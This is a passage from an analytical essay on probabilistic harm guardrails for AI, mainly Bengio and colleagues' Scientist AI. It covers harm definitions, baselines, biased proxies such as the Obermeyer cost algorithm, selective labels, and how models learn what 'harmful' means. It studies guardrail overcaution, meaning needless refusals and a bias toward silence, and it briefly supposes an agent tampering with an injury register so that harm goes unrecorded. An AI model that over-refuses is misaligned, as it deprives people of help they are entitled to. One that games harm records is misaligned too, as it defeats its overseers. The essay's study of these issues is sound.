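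### When refusing causes harm

Bengio and colleagues caution that the rule assumes withholding is the conservative option, meaning that nothing further happens if the system stays silent. Where silence carries its own risks, they say, choosing the threshold requires a separate analysis.

This assumption can easily fail for questions about painkillers. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how many tablets are dangerous. Most have already taken too many by mistake and want to know whether to go to hospital, and a few are considering a deliberate overdose.

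| Deaths among 1,000 people | Answer withheld | Answer released |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental overdose | 8 | 1 |
| Deliberate overdose | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** |

If H is "the person asking dies", releasing the answer lowers the log-odds of H by about 0.7, and the guardrail allows it. If H is "the person asking dies of a deliberate overdose", releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 0.7. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it, and five more people would die. The rule counts harm from refusing only if H includes that harm, and a designer who starts from a list of ways to misuse an answer will probably leave that harm out.

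Even a well-chosen H doesn't remove the bias towards silence. The second comparison measures added risk against a system that never answers, so never answering adds zero risk by definition, however many people die for lack of an answer. Silence is safe for most of the catastrophes that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, but the bias matters more if companies use the same rule for everyday requests.

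People may also disagree about whether the five deaths count as harm by the chatbot or only as a failure to help. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors. It misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the outcome can fairly be compared only with others that were possible under that policy. For the chatbot, much would depend on what users had been led to expect. If a health service had closed its telephone advice line and sent callers to the chatbot, they would have a strong claim to an answer.

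Silence is an even less reliable baseline when the guardrail checks an AI agent's actions. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping it could be more dangerous than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues say the designer needs a conservative default action for such cases, which means deciding in advance what counts as conservative for each kind of task.

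A comparison between releasing and withholding also leaves out the system's other options. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, so it steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. The manufacturer compares hitting the fence only with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says the car had a third option, which was to alert him so that he could swerve to safety.

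A chatbot usually has a third option. Here, it could state the dangerous dose and add phone numbers for a poison centre and a crisis line. Suppose this fuller answer would lead to only three deaths among the 1,000 people. The guardrail releases the plain answer because it saves five lives compared with silence, even though it leads to two more deaths than the fuller answer would.

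## Do records of past harm carry judgments of their own?

After a designer has defined the harm and chosen what to compare it with, the system still needs evidence about how often that harm happens. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* would even let recorded harm replace a written definition, but somebody would have to run the recording process and decide what to record.

Several organisations already keep records that might be useful for the painkiller question. Registrars file death certificates, hospitals enter codes for overdoses, poison centres log calls and chatbot companies store complaints. None of them set out to measure the effects of chatbot answers. Hospitals enter codes partly so that insurers will pay. A person who takes too many tablets, feels ill for two days and stays home may not appear in any of these records. California's SB 53 requires incident reports,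 which come from the companies whose models were involved.

Records of past harm have an advantage over a rater's label because they describe what happened to a person rather than what somebody thought of a sentence. But a record exists only if somebody was in a position to notice the event and considered that kind of event worth writing down.

### Harm that happened and harm that somebody recorded

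How much a system can learn from these records depends on whether they are accurate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes the two theories mentioned earlier. The occurrence theory sets H to 1 when harm has occurred, and the record theory sets H to 1 when somebody has recorded harm. As long as people record harm exactly when it occurs, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't change the prior odds between them.

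The odds change when the recording fails. Suppose 5 percent of the users who get a certain answer injure themselves, and then the office that keeps the register of injuries closes. From that day every new entry for H is 0. The occurrence theory assigns each 0 a probability of 95 percent, while the record theory, which takes the closure into account, assigns it 100 percent. If the two theories started out equally likely, after 100 cases the odds on the occurrence theory are 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 to 170. The harm estimate for the next user, averaged over the two theories, is then about 0.03 percent, although users are injuring themselves as often as before.

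The system reasonably favors the record theory, because that theory explains the register better than the occurrence theory does, and the register is all the system had to learn from. According to the paper, we should not expect the system to favor the occurrence theory by default, even if nobody makes a mistake in recording.

The paper mainly addresses the case where an agent causes the failure by finding an action that hurts people but leaves H at 0. It proposes that the guardrail keep a shortlist of plausible theories and act on whichever predicts the most harm. A theory is shortlisted if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every more likely theory. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably stay on the list for as long as the recording works. If tampering with the register also counts as harmful under the occurrence theory, the guardrail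 can then block the first attempt.

In the paper's toy experiment, a guardrail this cautious, with α close to 0, rejected almost every action. The protection also covers only the period before the recording first fails, and a real register of injuries has usually missed cases since it opened, such as those of injured people who stay at home. Harm to these people can go unrecorded even if the agent never tampers with the register.

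### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Developers have trained prediction systems on recorded outcomes for decades, so there is good evidence about what can go wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes the best-known case. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in full in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data science students.

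American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The places are costly, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

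The tool did not use race as an input, and no rater had labelled anyone. But among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with equal scores. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

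This happened because the tool predicted how much a patient would cost the next year, and the hospital used that number as a measure of how ill the patient would be. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers list several likely reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

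The tool predicted costs well for both groups. Around the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A company that checked the predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong, because both were accurate. The error was in treating recorded cost, a proxy, as if it were the quantity that mattered.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, in the same way, each to predict a different thing. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent for risk.

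| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding what it was built to find, and none does terribly at the other two tasks. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The data can't settle which model a hospital should use. Predicting cost is sensible if the aim is to save money, and the researchers call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, but it isn't sensible if the aim is to help the sickest people. Even the model in the bottom row involves a further choice about how to measure sickness, since a plain count of conditions gives mild arthritis the same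 weight as heart failure.

Human review did little to help. Doctors saw the scores along with other information about the patients, and 19.2 percent of those who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent that random enrolment within each band of scores would have produced.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent without any new statistical technique. This favours forecasting, since nobody could have corrected a set of raters' labels so easily. But the correction required people to notice who was missing from the program and to decide what the program was for.

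A guardrail could make the same mistake. If its designer defined H as "the user needs emergency treatment costing over $10,000", because insurers keep excellent records of that, the system would underestimate the harm to people who are hurt and can't get to a hospital. It would release answers that were dangerous mainly to those people, even though its forecasts of hospital bills were well calibrated.

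### Choosing a better target

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, returns to the cost case with AEquity, a method for catching such mistakes earlier by comparing how well a model can learn about different groups. The researchers took 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, with equal numbers from each race, and labelled them in turn by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased outcome to predict. A developer could therefore run the check with little data before building anything, but it can only choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded and thought to propose.

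*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost measure would have passed ordinary tests of validity, because cost is reliable, well measured and predictable. It objects that cost is not "an ethically adequate stand-in for need" when groups have unequal access to care. It also warns that such faults can stay hidden if ethical review starts only after a model has been trained. On this view, deciding whether a proxy is good enough is partly an ethical judgment, and someone has to make it before the forecasting begins.

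Arrests are another proxy. Police forces have bought software to predict crime, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that it predicts measured crime, which also reflects how closely the police watch different groups. Suppose 10 percent of the people in each of two equally large neighbourhoods commit an offence in a year. Police catch half of the offenders in Northside and a fifth of those in Southside, so the arrest rates are 5 and 2 percent. A model without data on where people live gives everyone a 3.5 percent risk of arrest. Adding that data makes the predicted risk two and a half times as high in Northside as in Southside. This makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at comparing how likely people are to offend.

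*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines which inputs to use when the target is only a proxy, and applies this to the health cost case. The question matters for world models because their designers hope to give them nearly all available data. More inputs normally improve a forecast, but if H is a recorded quantity, they may mostly help the system learn the habits of whoever records it.

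Child-welfare agencies face a similar problem. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh began using in 2016, scores calls to a child-abuse hotline. It was built to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years, because no agency has a list of which children were abused. A placement is an official decision, so the tool is partly predicting what caseworkers and judges will do. Removal is also unlikely when the county doesn't investigate a call, whether or not the child is being abused.

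### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Statisticians call this last problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A guardrail's own decisions create this problem. Somebody may later find out what a user did with an answer the system released, but if the system withheld the answer, the records can show only what happened without it.

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the consequences of released answers to a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations, but never during the same training run. Over several rounds, the predictor would therefore learn much more about the kinds of answers it had released than about the kinds it had refused.

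Suppose the predictor has two equally plausible theories about a new kind of answer. One puts the risk of injury at 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent. The average is 2.55 percent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 percent refuses. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, releasing 100 answers would probably cause no injuries. That result would favour the low-risk theory by about 150 to 1 and lower the estimate to roughly 0.13 percent, well below the threshold. But the system never releases those answers, so it will keep refusing unless evidence comes from elsewhere.

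A risk estimate that is too low tends to get corrected, but only after users are hurt. If the predictor puts the risk at 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent, the system releases the answer and about 50 of the next 1,000 users get hurt. As long as somebody records the injuries, the next training run will raise the estimate. Over time, the remaining mistakes will mostly be needless refusals, along with low estimates that led to injuries nobody recorded.

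An obvious solution is to release a few doubtful answers at random and see what happens. Doctors do something like this in clinical trials, with consent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* avoids relying on such experiments because they can do harm themselves. It suggests limiting excessive caution by having the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This might work well, but somebody has to choose the mentor, and the mentor's idea of what is harmless then becomes part of the data.

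For common questions, evidence from other sources can fill much of the gap. People have read the maximum dose on painkiller packets for decades, and a predictor can learn from what happened to them even if no chatbot has ever given the figure. The predictor has less evidence when a chatbot is the only practical source of an answer, and there are no records of unprecedented harms.

### Can a world model correct the records?

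A defender of Scientist AI could reply that these are failures of crude models. The hospital's software predicted the next bill from past bills. A world model is supposed to explain why the bills are what they are, and a good explanation would include the fact that some patients are ill but can't get appointments.

The 2026 design has features that support this reply. Bengio and colleagues require the system to treat the truth of each claim in the data as a separate, unobserved fact. "The clinic reported no injury" and "there was no injury" are different statements with different probabilities, so the system can distinguish harm from a record of harm. Each entry also comes with its source and date, which helps the predictor learn how reliable each source is. The mathematics also includes variables that represent which statements ended up in the dataset, so a theory can describe how events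 come to be recorded as well as how they happen.

Bengio and colleagues expect theories that include hidden facts to do better because such theories explain more observations with fewer assumptions. If a drug damages the liver, that one fact accounts for warnings from doctors, complaints from patients and odd results from laboratories in several countries. A theory that mentioned only what people said would have to explain each separately. The researchers present this as an unproven assumption for engineers to test.

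It would probably have worked in the health cost case. The hospital had blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as bills, and they showed that patients with equal bills were not equally ill. A predictor with both kinds of data could have reached the researchers' conclusion, provided that someone asked it about illness, but even a perfect world model would have forecast cost if the designer had asked for that.

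Correction is possible here because independent evidence of the hidden quantity existed. Two incomplete records can sometimes be enough to estimate a total. Suppose a hospital lists 200 overdoses in a city and a poison centre lists 150, with 30 people on both lists. The hospital therefore saw a fifth of the poison centre's cases. If it also saw a fifth of all cases, there were about 1,000 overdoses, although the two lists together contain only 320 people. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

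The calculation works only if the lists are independent. If the poison centre sends many of its callers to the hospital, 100 people might appear on both lists, and the same calculation would give only 300 overdoses, however many other people stayed at home. A good world model might allow for the referrals, but it would still need some evidence about the people who contacted neither place, such as a household survey.

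Without independent evidence, injury reports can't establish how many people were injured. If 2 percent of users report an injury, perhaps 4 percent were injured and half of them reported it, or perhaps 20 percent were injured and a tenth reported it. Collecting more reports won't show which is true, because both would produce the same reports. If the threshold for refusing is a 10 percent injury rate, the system should release the answer in the first case and refuse in the second. Its estimate will depend on its prior and on whatever it has learned about reporting in other settings. Kusner and Loftus argue in a 2020 commentary that data alone generally can't identify the right causal model, because many models could have produced the same data. They recommend adding experiments and expert knowledge, and stating the remaining assumptions openly.

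Correcting for missing records also makes a forecast harder to check. Suppose the forecast is that 4 percent of users will be injured, but only 2 percent appear in the register. Either the forecast is too high or the register is missing half the injuries, and we can't tell which by comparing the two numbers. One of the best arguments for forecasts over labels was that events can show a forecast to be wrong. When harms often go unrecorded, someone has to find out what happened before the forecast can be tested that way.

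The 2026 design admits direct measurements as facts, but instruments can be misleading too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Their accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin, which has systematically biased the readings. If the dataset records that "the oximeter displayed 95 percent", the predictor can learn to adjust for the patient. If it records that "the patient's oxygen saturation was 95 percent", it treats the error as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect mis-specified observations to be rare, but a device that misreads one group of patients will do so in every hospital that uses it. They recommend checks on data quality and more caution where the data are doubtful.

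Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions among the things that nobody can observe and the system can only infer. This matters if H is "the person asking dies of a deliberate overdose". A coroner who finds an empty packet and no note has to judge what the dead person meant to do, and the statistics record that ruling. Better statistics might show that some coroners return such rulings more readily than others, but they would not show which of the doubtful deaths were deliberate.

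In other cases, there may be no hidden number to recover. When a caseworker records neglect because a nine-year-old was home alone for an afternoon, another caseworker may accept the facts but disagree that they amount to neglect. A world model could learn to predict both caseworkers' findings, but to correct them it would need a standard of neglect that doesn't come from caseworkers. The difficulty would then be the meaning of "neglect" rather than the quality of the records.

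### What "neutral" data would have to mean

In the safety argument of their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral starting point. They say that the prior and the dataset should be "purely epistemic inputs", used only to find out what is true. The prior should be broad, for example by favouring short theories whatever they imply about harm. Nobody should have picked the data to make the finished system bring about a particular result. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks of that kind from their analysis, and they think it very unlikely that anyone would select data this way by accident.

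The assumption seems plausible for the coordinated catastrophes they have in mind. It is also weaker than the word "neutral" might suggest, because it concerns why people chose the data, not what the data leave out. The insurers who kept the bills weren't trying to keep Black patients out of a care program, and neither was the company that trained a model on those bills. The assumption would therefore hold for the bills, even though they reflected many earlier decisions about whom to treat and how much to spend.

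The data must also be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it must come to contain everything about the world's causal structure that the observable facts could reveal. But "observable" covers only what somebody might actually record and anything that follows from it. If nobody would ever record a certain kind of injury, and nothing else in the records implies it, a dataset can fully meet the requirement without containing any trace of that injury.

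A prior that favours short theories might make such gaps worse. The theory that everyone who is injured reports it is shorter than one that describes who reports and who doesn't, so the prior slightly favours taking records at face value. Evidence of under-reporting in other fields could easily outweigh this, since the predictor can apply what it learns from one register to another. However, it would have to learn about under-reporting from registers that somebody has already checked.

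Gaps in the records also affect the paper's definition of safety. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the odds of H by too much, but they measure that rise with the posterior, not with the true probabilities. Suppose an answer often injures people without health insurance, and the records cover only people who have it. The posterior may then put the added risk near zero. If it does, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will release the answer, and the paper's definition won't class it as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, which in this example depends on whether anyone asked uninsured people about their injuries.

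## What does a predictor learn about the meaning of the word "harmful"?

Designers who find it too hard to settle on deaths, disability weights and baselines in advance could state H in ordinary language, as "this answer harms someone", and let the predictor learn from its data what that means. Bengio and colleagues gave a reason for doing this in 2025. They thought it impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case, just as it is hard to draft a law without loopholes. A system trained on a large library might well understand "harm" better than any definition a designer could write.

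Using harm forecasts would free refusals from the labellers' judgments only if the predictor learned which things are harmful, not just which things people call harmful. Scientist AI has a better chance of learning what is harmful than an ordinary language model does, because its designers separate facts from what people say about them.

### How a moral claim enters the data

Suppose a columnist wrote in 2019 that torture is wrong. The dataset records this as a communication act, and the record is accurate whether or not torture is wrong. The predictor then has to explain why the columnist wrote it. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes possible causes, such as the columnist's upbringing, a recent news story or a wish to please readers, and the predictor gives each a probability. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to always include the truth of the claim as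 a candidate cause, so the predictor also gives a probability to "torture is wrong" itself.

They added this requirement because most writing outside mathematics and the sciences consists of claims people make. A predictor trained only on statements like "the columnist wrote X" might learn to imitate columnists without learning to judge whether X is true.

Bengio and colleagues say that the designers need not assume either moral realism or non-cognitivism for the system to process moral sentences. Moral realists think that "torture is wrong" is true whatever anyone thinks of torture, while non-cognitivists think that it expresses disapproval, rather like "Boo!", and is neither true nor false. Their reason for assuming neither view is that both sides agree that "the columnist said torture is wrong" is either true or false. As mentioned earlier, their accuracy argument covers only claims with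 a determinate truth value, and nothing guarantees that the system will reach the moral truth.

The reply works for records of what people said, such as a columnist's statement, but a guardrail depends on the probability of H itself. If H contains the word "harms", the system has to assign a probability to the claim that something is harmful.

The system also has to sort claims from preferences such as "Red is the best color". Its designer must decide whether "mockery is harmful" is a preference or a claim like "this mushroom is poisonous". If it is a preference, the designer has to rewrite H as a question about what people prefer. If it is a claim, the predictor will give it a probability, which could match the posterior exactly and still be far from the moral truth.

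### What would a hidden moral fact explain?

One hidden fact, such as the drug's damage to the liver in the earlier example, can explain what many people say as well as things that nobody said.

Suppose anglers complain that a compound, C, kills fish, and the manufacturer denies it. A laboratory then puts ten fish in water containing C, and eight die. Assume each fish has a 90 percent chance of dying if C is deadly and a 10 percent chance if it is harmless. The result is then about 530,000 (9⁶) times as likely if C is deadly as if it is harmless. A predictor that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against C being deadly would end with odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour. It could also use the result to work out whether the anglers or the manufacturer had been right, and how far to trust each of them about other chemicals.

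Now suppose the hidden fact is that mocking a colleague's weight is harmful. That fact would help explain why many people have said it is, but it is less clear what else it would explain.

A moral realist can answer that harmfulness explains a good deal. People whose colleagues mock them may sleep badly, avoid meetings and leave their jobs, and researchers can measure all of these effects without asking anyone for a moral opinion. Starvation, loneliness and a broken leg have almost nothing physical in common, yet people nearly everywhere try to avoid all three and warn their children about them. The realist thinks the simplest explanation is that all three are harmful and that people can tell. On this view, harmfulness is like poor health, a broad property that doctors can't see directly but that explains many different signs.

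An opponent can accept all of those observations and deny that harmfulness explains any of them. Mockery causes shame, shame disturbs sleep, and people who feel ashamed at work look for another job. A theory with those links already predicts the data. Adding "and all of this is harmful" makes the theory longer without improving any prediction, and the system's prior penalises length. The opponent can also explain talk of harm, since people dislike pain and learn from their parents to call painful things harmful. The objection works if the data would look the same without moral facts, even if such facts exist.

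The realist can reply that people's moral opinions are themselves evidence, because people are better than chance at recognising harm. Suppose 60 out of 100 writers say that boxing promoters harm the boxers they hire, and 40 say that they don't. If each writer has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, these opinions favour "harmful" by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. But if each writer has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the same opinions favour "not harmful" by the same factor. The data fit equally well whether the promoters do harm and the writers are fairly reliable, or the promoters don't and the writers are fairly unreliable, so which is more probable depends on the prior.

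With chemicals, the predictor can avoid this difficulty by comparing what writers said with how many fish died. The realist might propose a similar check for morality, in which we see whether writers get clear cases such as torture right and, if they do, trust them on boxing. This is roughly how we decide whose moral advice to take. However, someone has to choose a small set of clear cases and label them with the correct answers. Writers who are right about torture may also be no better than chance on boxing.

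The realist's case is strongest for harms that show up in people's health and in what they can do. It is much weaker when people agree on all the effects and disagree only about whether they amount to harm. Two people can agree that a boxer enjoys the sport, chose it freely and will probably have memory problems at 60, and still disagree about whether the promoter harms him. If there is a correct answer, it is hard to see what observation would lead a predictor to it.

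### When usage fixes the meaning

A predictor can still learn how people use the word "harmful". Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden fact to get its meaning from everything connected with it, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the reliability of different sources. If the predictor gave a phrase like "kills fish" an odd meaning, that meaning might fit a few records but would conflict with the rest. Their argument is informal and not a proof.

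The argument works well for fish because the laboratory results don't depend on how anyone uses words. For "harmful", much more of the evidence is language, particularly in disputed cases, so the meaning that fits best is likely to be close to "what these writers would call harmful". If so, the value judgments come from the people who wrote the training data instead of from the raters.

This would still be an improvement in some ways. In one of the labelling projects described earlier, six students decided the borderline cases, whereas a large corpus contains the work of millions of people, who mostly wrote for their own reasons. Because the records also include sources and dates, a predictor could estimate separately what nurses, Texans or people writing in 1950 would call harmful. A company could then see where these groups differ, which nobody can do with a trained refusal.

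But nobody chose the writers to represent anyone. People who publish a lot leave more evidence of how they use the word "harmful" than people who rarely write. A pollster with an unrepresentative sample would give more weight to underrepresented groups, and a predictor with information about who wrote what could do the same. Somebody would still have to choose which population the weights should match. It could be the chatbot's users, the citizens of one country, everyone alive or the people an answer is about, and these groups may disagree about what is harmful.

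Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a real system with pairs of questions, one about a fact and one about what people say. "Does C kill fish?" and "Would most anglers say that C kills fish?" should get different answers whenever most anglers are wrong, which a laboratory can check. The same test is harder to interpret for "Is eating meat harmful?" and "Would most people call eating meat harmful?" If the answers to such pairs always match, the predictor has probably learned how people use the word. If its answers are that eating meat is harmful but that most people wouldn't call it harmful, it may have learned a moral truth or it may have learned how vegetarians use the word, and no laboratory test could determine which.

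### Whose moral views do models absorb from text?

The best available evidence about what a system learns from a large corpus comes from language models. They are an imperfect stand-in for the predictor, because they learn to continue text rather than explain it, and Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start the finished predictor from one. But their 2025 plan includes short-term guardrails adapted from existing language models, and the evidence applies directly to those.

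Delphi was an early attempt to teach a model morality from records of people's judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data as 1.7 million "descriptive judgments" on everyday situations. The judgments came from existing datasets, and Delphi's developers kept the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), anyone could type a situation into a web page and get back a verdict with a short comment. The developers said that Delphi described people's ethics rather than prescribing any. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a model can't produce moral judgments without creating and reinforcing norms. It pointed out that a description of what people think should be expected to include conflicting answers, but a system that gives a single verdict has to resolve them.

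The objection applies more strongly to a guardrail. The predictor could correctly describe an answer as one that most of these writers would call harmful. But a guardrail that blocks the answer for that reason turns the writers' opinion into a rule for someone who may not share it.

Delphi learned from labelled verdicts, so it doesn't show what ordinary text would have taught it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models trained only to predict text against their fine-tuned versions. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short scenarios about each concern and recorded its internal activity. They then found a direction in that activity for each concern by subtracting the average activity for other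 scenarios from the activity for scenarios about that concern.

These directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions shifted its moral judgments predictably. The structure existed before fine-tuning, which changed only parts of it. So a model can learn to tell cruelty from disloyalty without any rater's help, but that ability doesn't determine which of the two it will treat as worse.

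*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared several models' moral judgments with international surveys. One was GPT-2 Large, an old model trained only on text. On sex before marriage, the variance was 0.219 in the survey answers and 0.008 in the model's, so the model reproduced almost none of the disagreement. It also rated the practice as acceptable on average (0.454), while the survey average was disapproving (−0.244). In general, the tested models made moral views look more uniform and more liberal than they are. Models trained on many languages were not convincingly better than models trained on one.

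GPT-2 Large is very weak by current standards, and it probably made some of its errors because it misunderstood the questions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that large fine-tuned models often had moderate to high correlations with surveyed opinion, though sizable gaps remained on sensitive topics and in some cultures. More capable predictors will probably describe other people's morals even better. It is harder to say whose morals they will use when someone asks what is harmful.

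In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples from six training datasets and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the documents used in the first stage of training had a political leaning, but in those datasets left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In two datasets used for fine-tuning, they were about 4.5 and 6.3 times as common.

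The researchers then compared positions in the documents on eight policy issues, such as immigration and welfare, with the answers of models trained on those documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the only model with public data from every stage, the correlation was about 0.91 before fine-tuning and rose to 0.96 after the first round. For another model, Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

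Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that the documents caused the models' opinions. The positions in the datasets were also so similar that each model would probably have matched another model's training data nearly as well as its own. Still, OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after fine-tuning, so raters can't be the only source of its political views. This matters for "harmful" because the left and right often apply the word to different things, such as deporting migrants or raising taxes. A predictor that records who said what needn't weight opinions by the number of documents, but it would need some other way to weight each side's usage.

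Fine-tuning seems to matter too. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the Americans did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. The gap was largest for loyalty, which was tested with scenarios such as an employee joking with competitors about his own company's bad year. At most companies, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public. Kirgis could not determine whether the differences came from the training text or from fine-tuning, but models from the same company tended to resemble one another, which suggests that fine-tuning played a part.

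In a much larger comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and placed the answers on the same ten scales of values as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484 on the paper's measure). Of 21 models described in detail, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any single country. Zhang and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the training that makes models safe and controllable. If they are right, a Scientist AI without such training would avoid much of it and might be able to represent a wider range of moral views than today's chatbots do, although it would still have learned the word "harmful" from an unrepresentative set of writers.

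### Refusing under any plausible reading

The 2025 proposal partly addresses this, because its guardrail rejects an answer that is too likely to violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. The predictor therefore doesn't have to use a single meaning of "harm".

Suppose the rule is "do not harm anyone", and a user asks for a joke about a colleague's weight to tell at an office party. The predictor assigns a probability to each of three readings of "harm".

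| Reading of "harm" | Weight | Chance that the joke causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or illness | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Distress that lasts for weeks | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Being demeaned in front of others | 0.05 | 0.90 |

One way to combine these is to average them by weight, which gives 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.077. With a threshold of 0.2, the system writes the joke.

The 2025 rule gives a very different result. The chance of violating at least one reading can't be lower than the chance of violating the third, which is 0.90, so the system refuses. But the rule covers only plausible readings. If the third reading is excluded as too unlikely, the chance of violating at least one of the other two is between 0.10 and 0.11, and the system writes the joke. The system therefore refuses if a reading needs a weight of at least 0.04 to count as plausible, and writes the joke if it needs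 0.10, even though the forecast of how the colleague will feel and the weight of each reading are the same in both cases.

The 2026 version has no separate step for listing readings. Bengio and colleagues instead want the predictor's posterior to include its uncertainty about what a statement means, and they require that it not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data do so. They expect a dangerous reading to then push the guardrail towards withholding the answer without any special rule. This amounts to averaging over the readings. In the example, the third reading raises the estimate from about 0.034 to 0.077, a change in the right direction but not a large one. The 2026 guardrail compares log-odds, so the threshold of 0.2 doesn't carry over to it. But with any fixed threshold, a reading with a small enough weight will have little effect on the decision.

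Averaging also makes the choice of corpus more important. If the predictor gave the third reading a weight of 0.20 and the first only 0.55, the average would be about 0.21 and the system would refuse. A corpus with fewer medical and legal documents and more advice columns about working life might shift the weights that far. Under the 2025 rule, this shift would not change the result as long as the third reading already counted as plausible.

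The 2025 rule therefore protects people whose sense of harm is unusual. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest that a reply should count as unsafe if any group would consider it unsafe. The rule's caution also suits catastrophic risks. If there is a 5 percent chance that "loss of human control" covers what an AI agent is about to do, few people would want the guardrail to ignore that chance.

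The same caution can easily become excessive for everyday requests. Suppose there are 20 plausible readings and an answer has a 2 percent chance of violating each one. If these chances are independent, the answer has about a 33 percent chance of violating at least one, and the system refuses it even though it is very probably fine on any particular reading. If the readings overlap almost completely, the chance stays close to 2 percent. The result therefore depends partly on how many separate readings the system generates.

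Some plausible readings of "harmful" also conflict. Telling an adult who asks the maximum dose of a painkiller is harmful on one reading because a few people might misuse the information, while withholding it is harmful on another because the adult is left to guess. Bengio and colleagues say that when some readings of a policy suggest harm, the guardrail can point towards the safest option. Here each option is harmful on one of the readings, so somebody has to decide which reading matters more.

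It also matters what the weights measure. A weight of 0.05 could mean a 5 percent chance that being demeaned is a harm, which brings back the difficulties about moral facts. Or it could mean a 5 percent chance that the designer had this in mind when writing the rule. That is an ordinary question about a person, and the quickest way to answer it is to ask the designer. But a designer who never thought about jokes at office parties may not have meant anything about them, and would have to decide now whether they count as harmful.

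## Can a predictor report probabilities and leave every value judgment to others?

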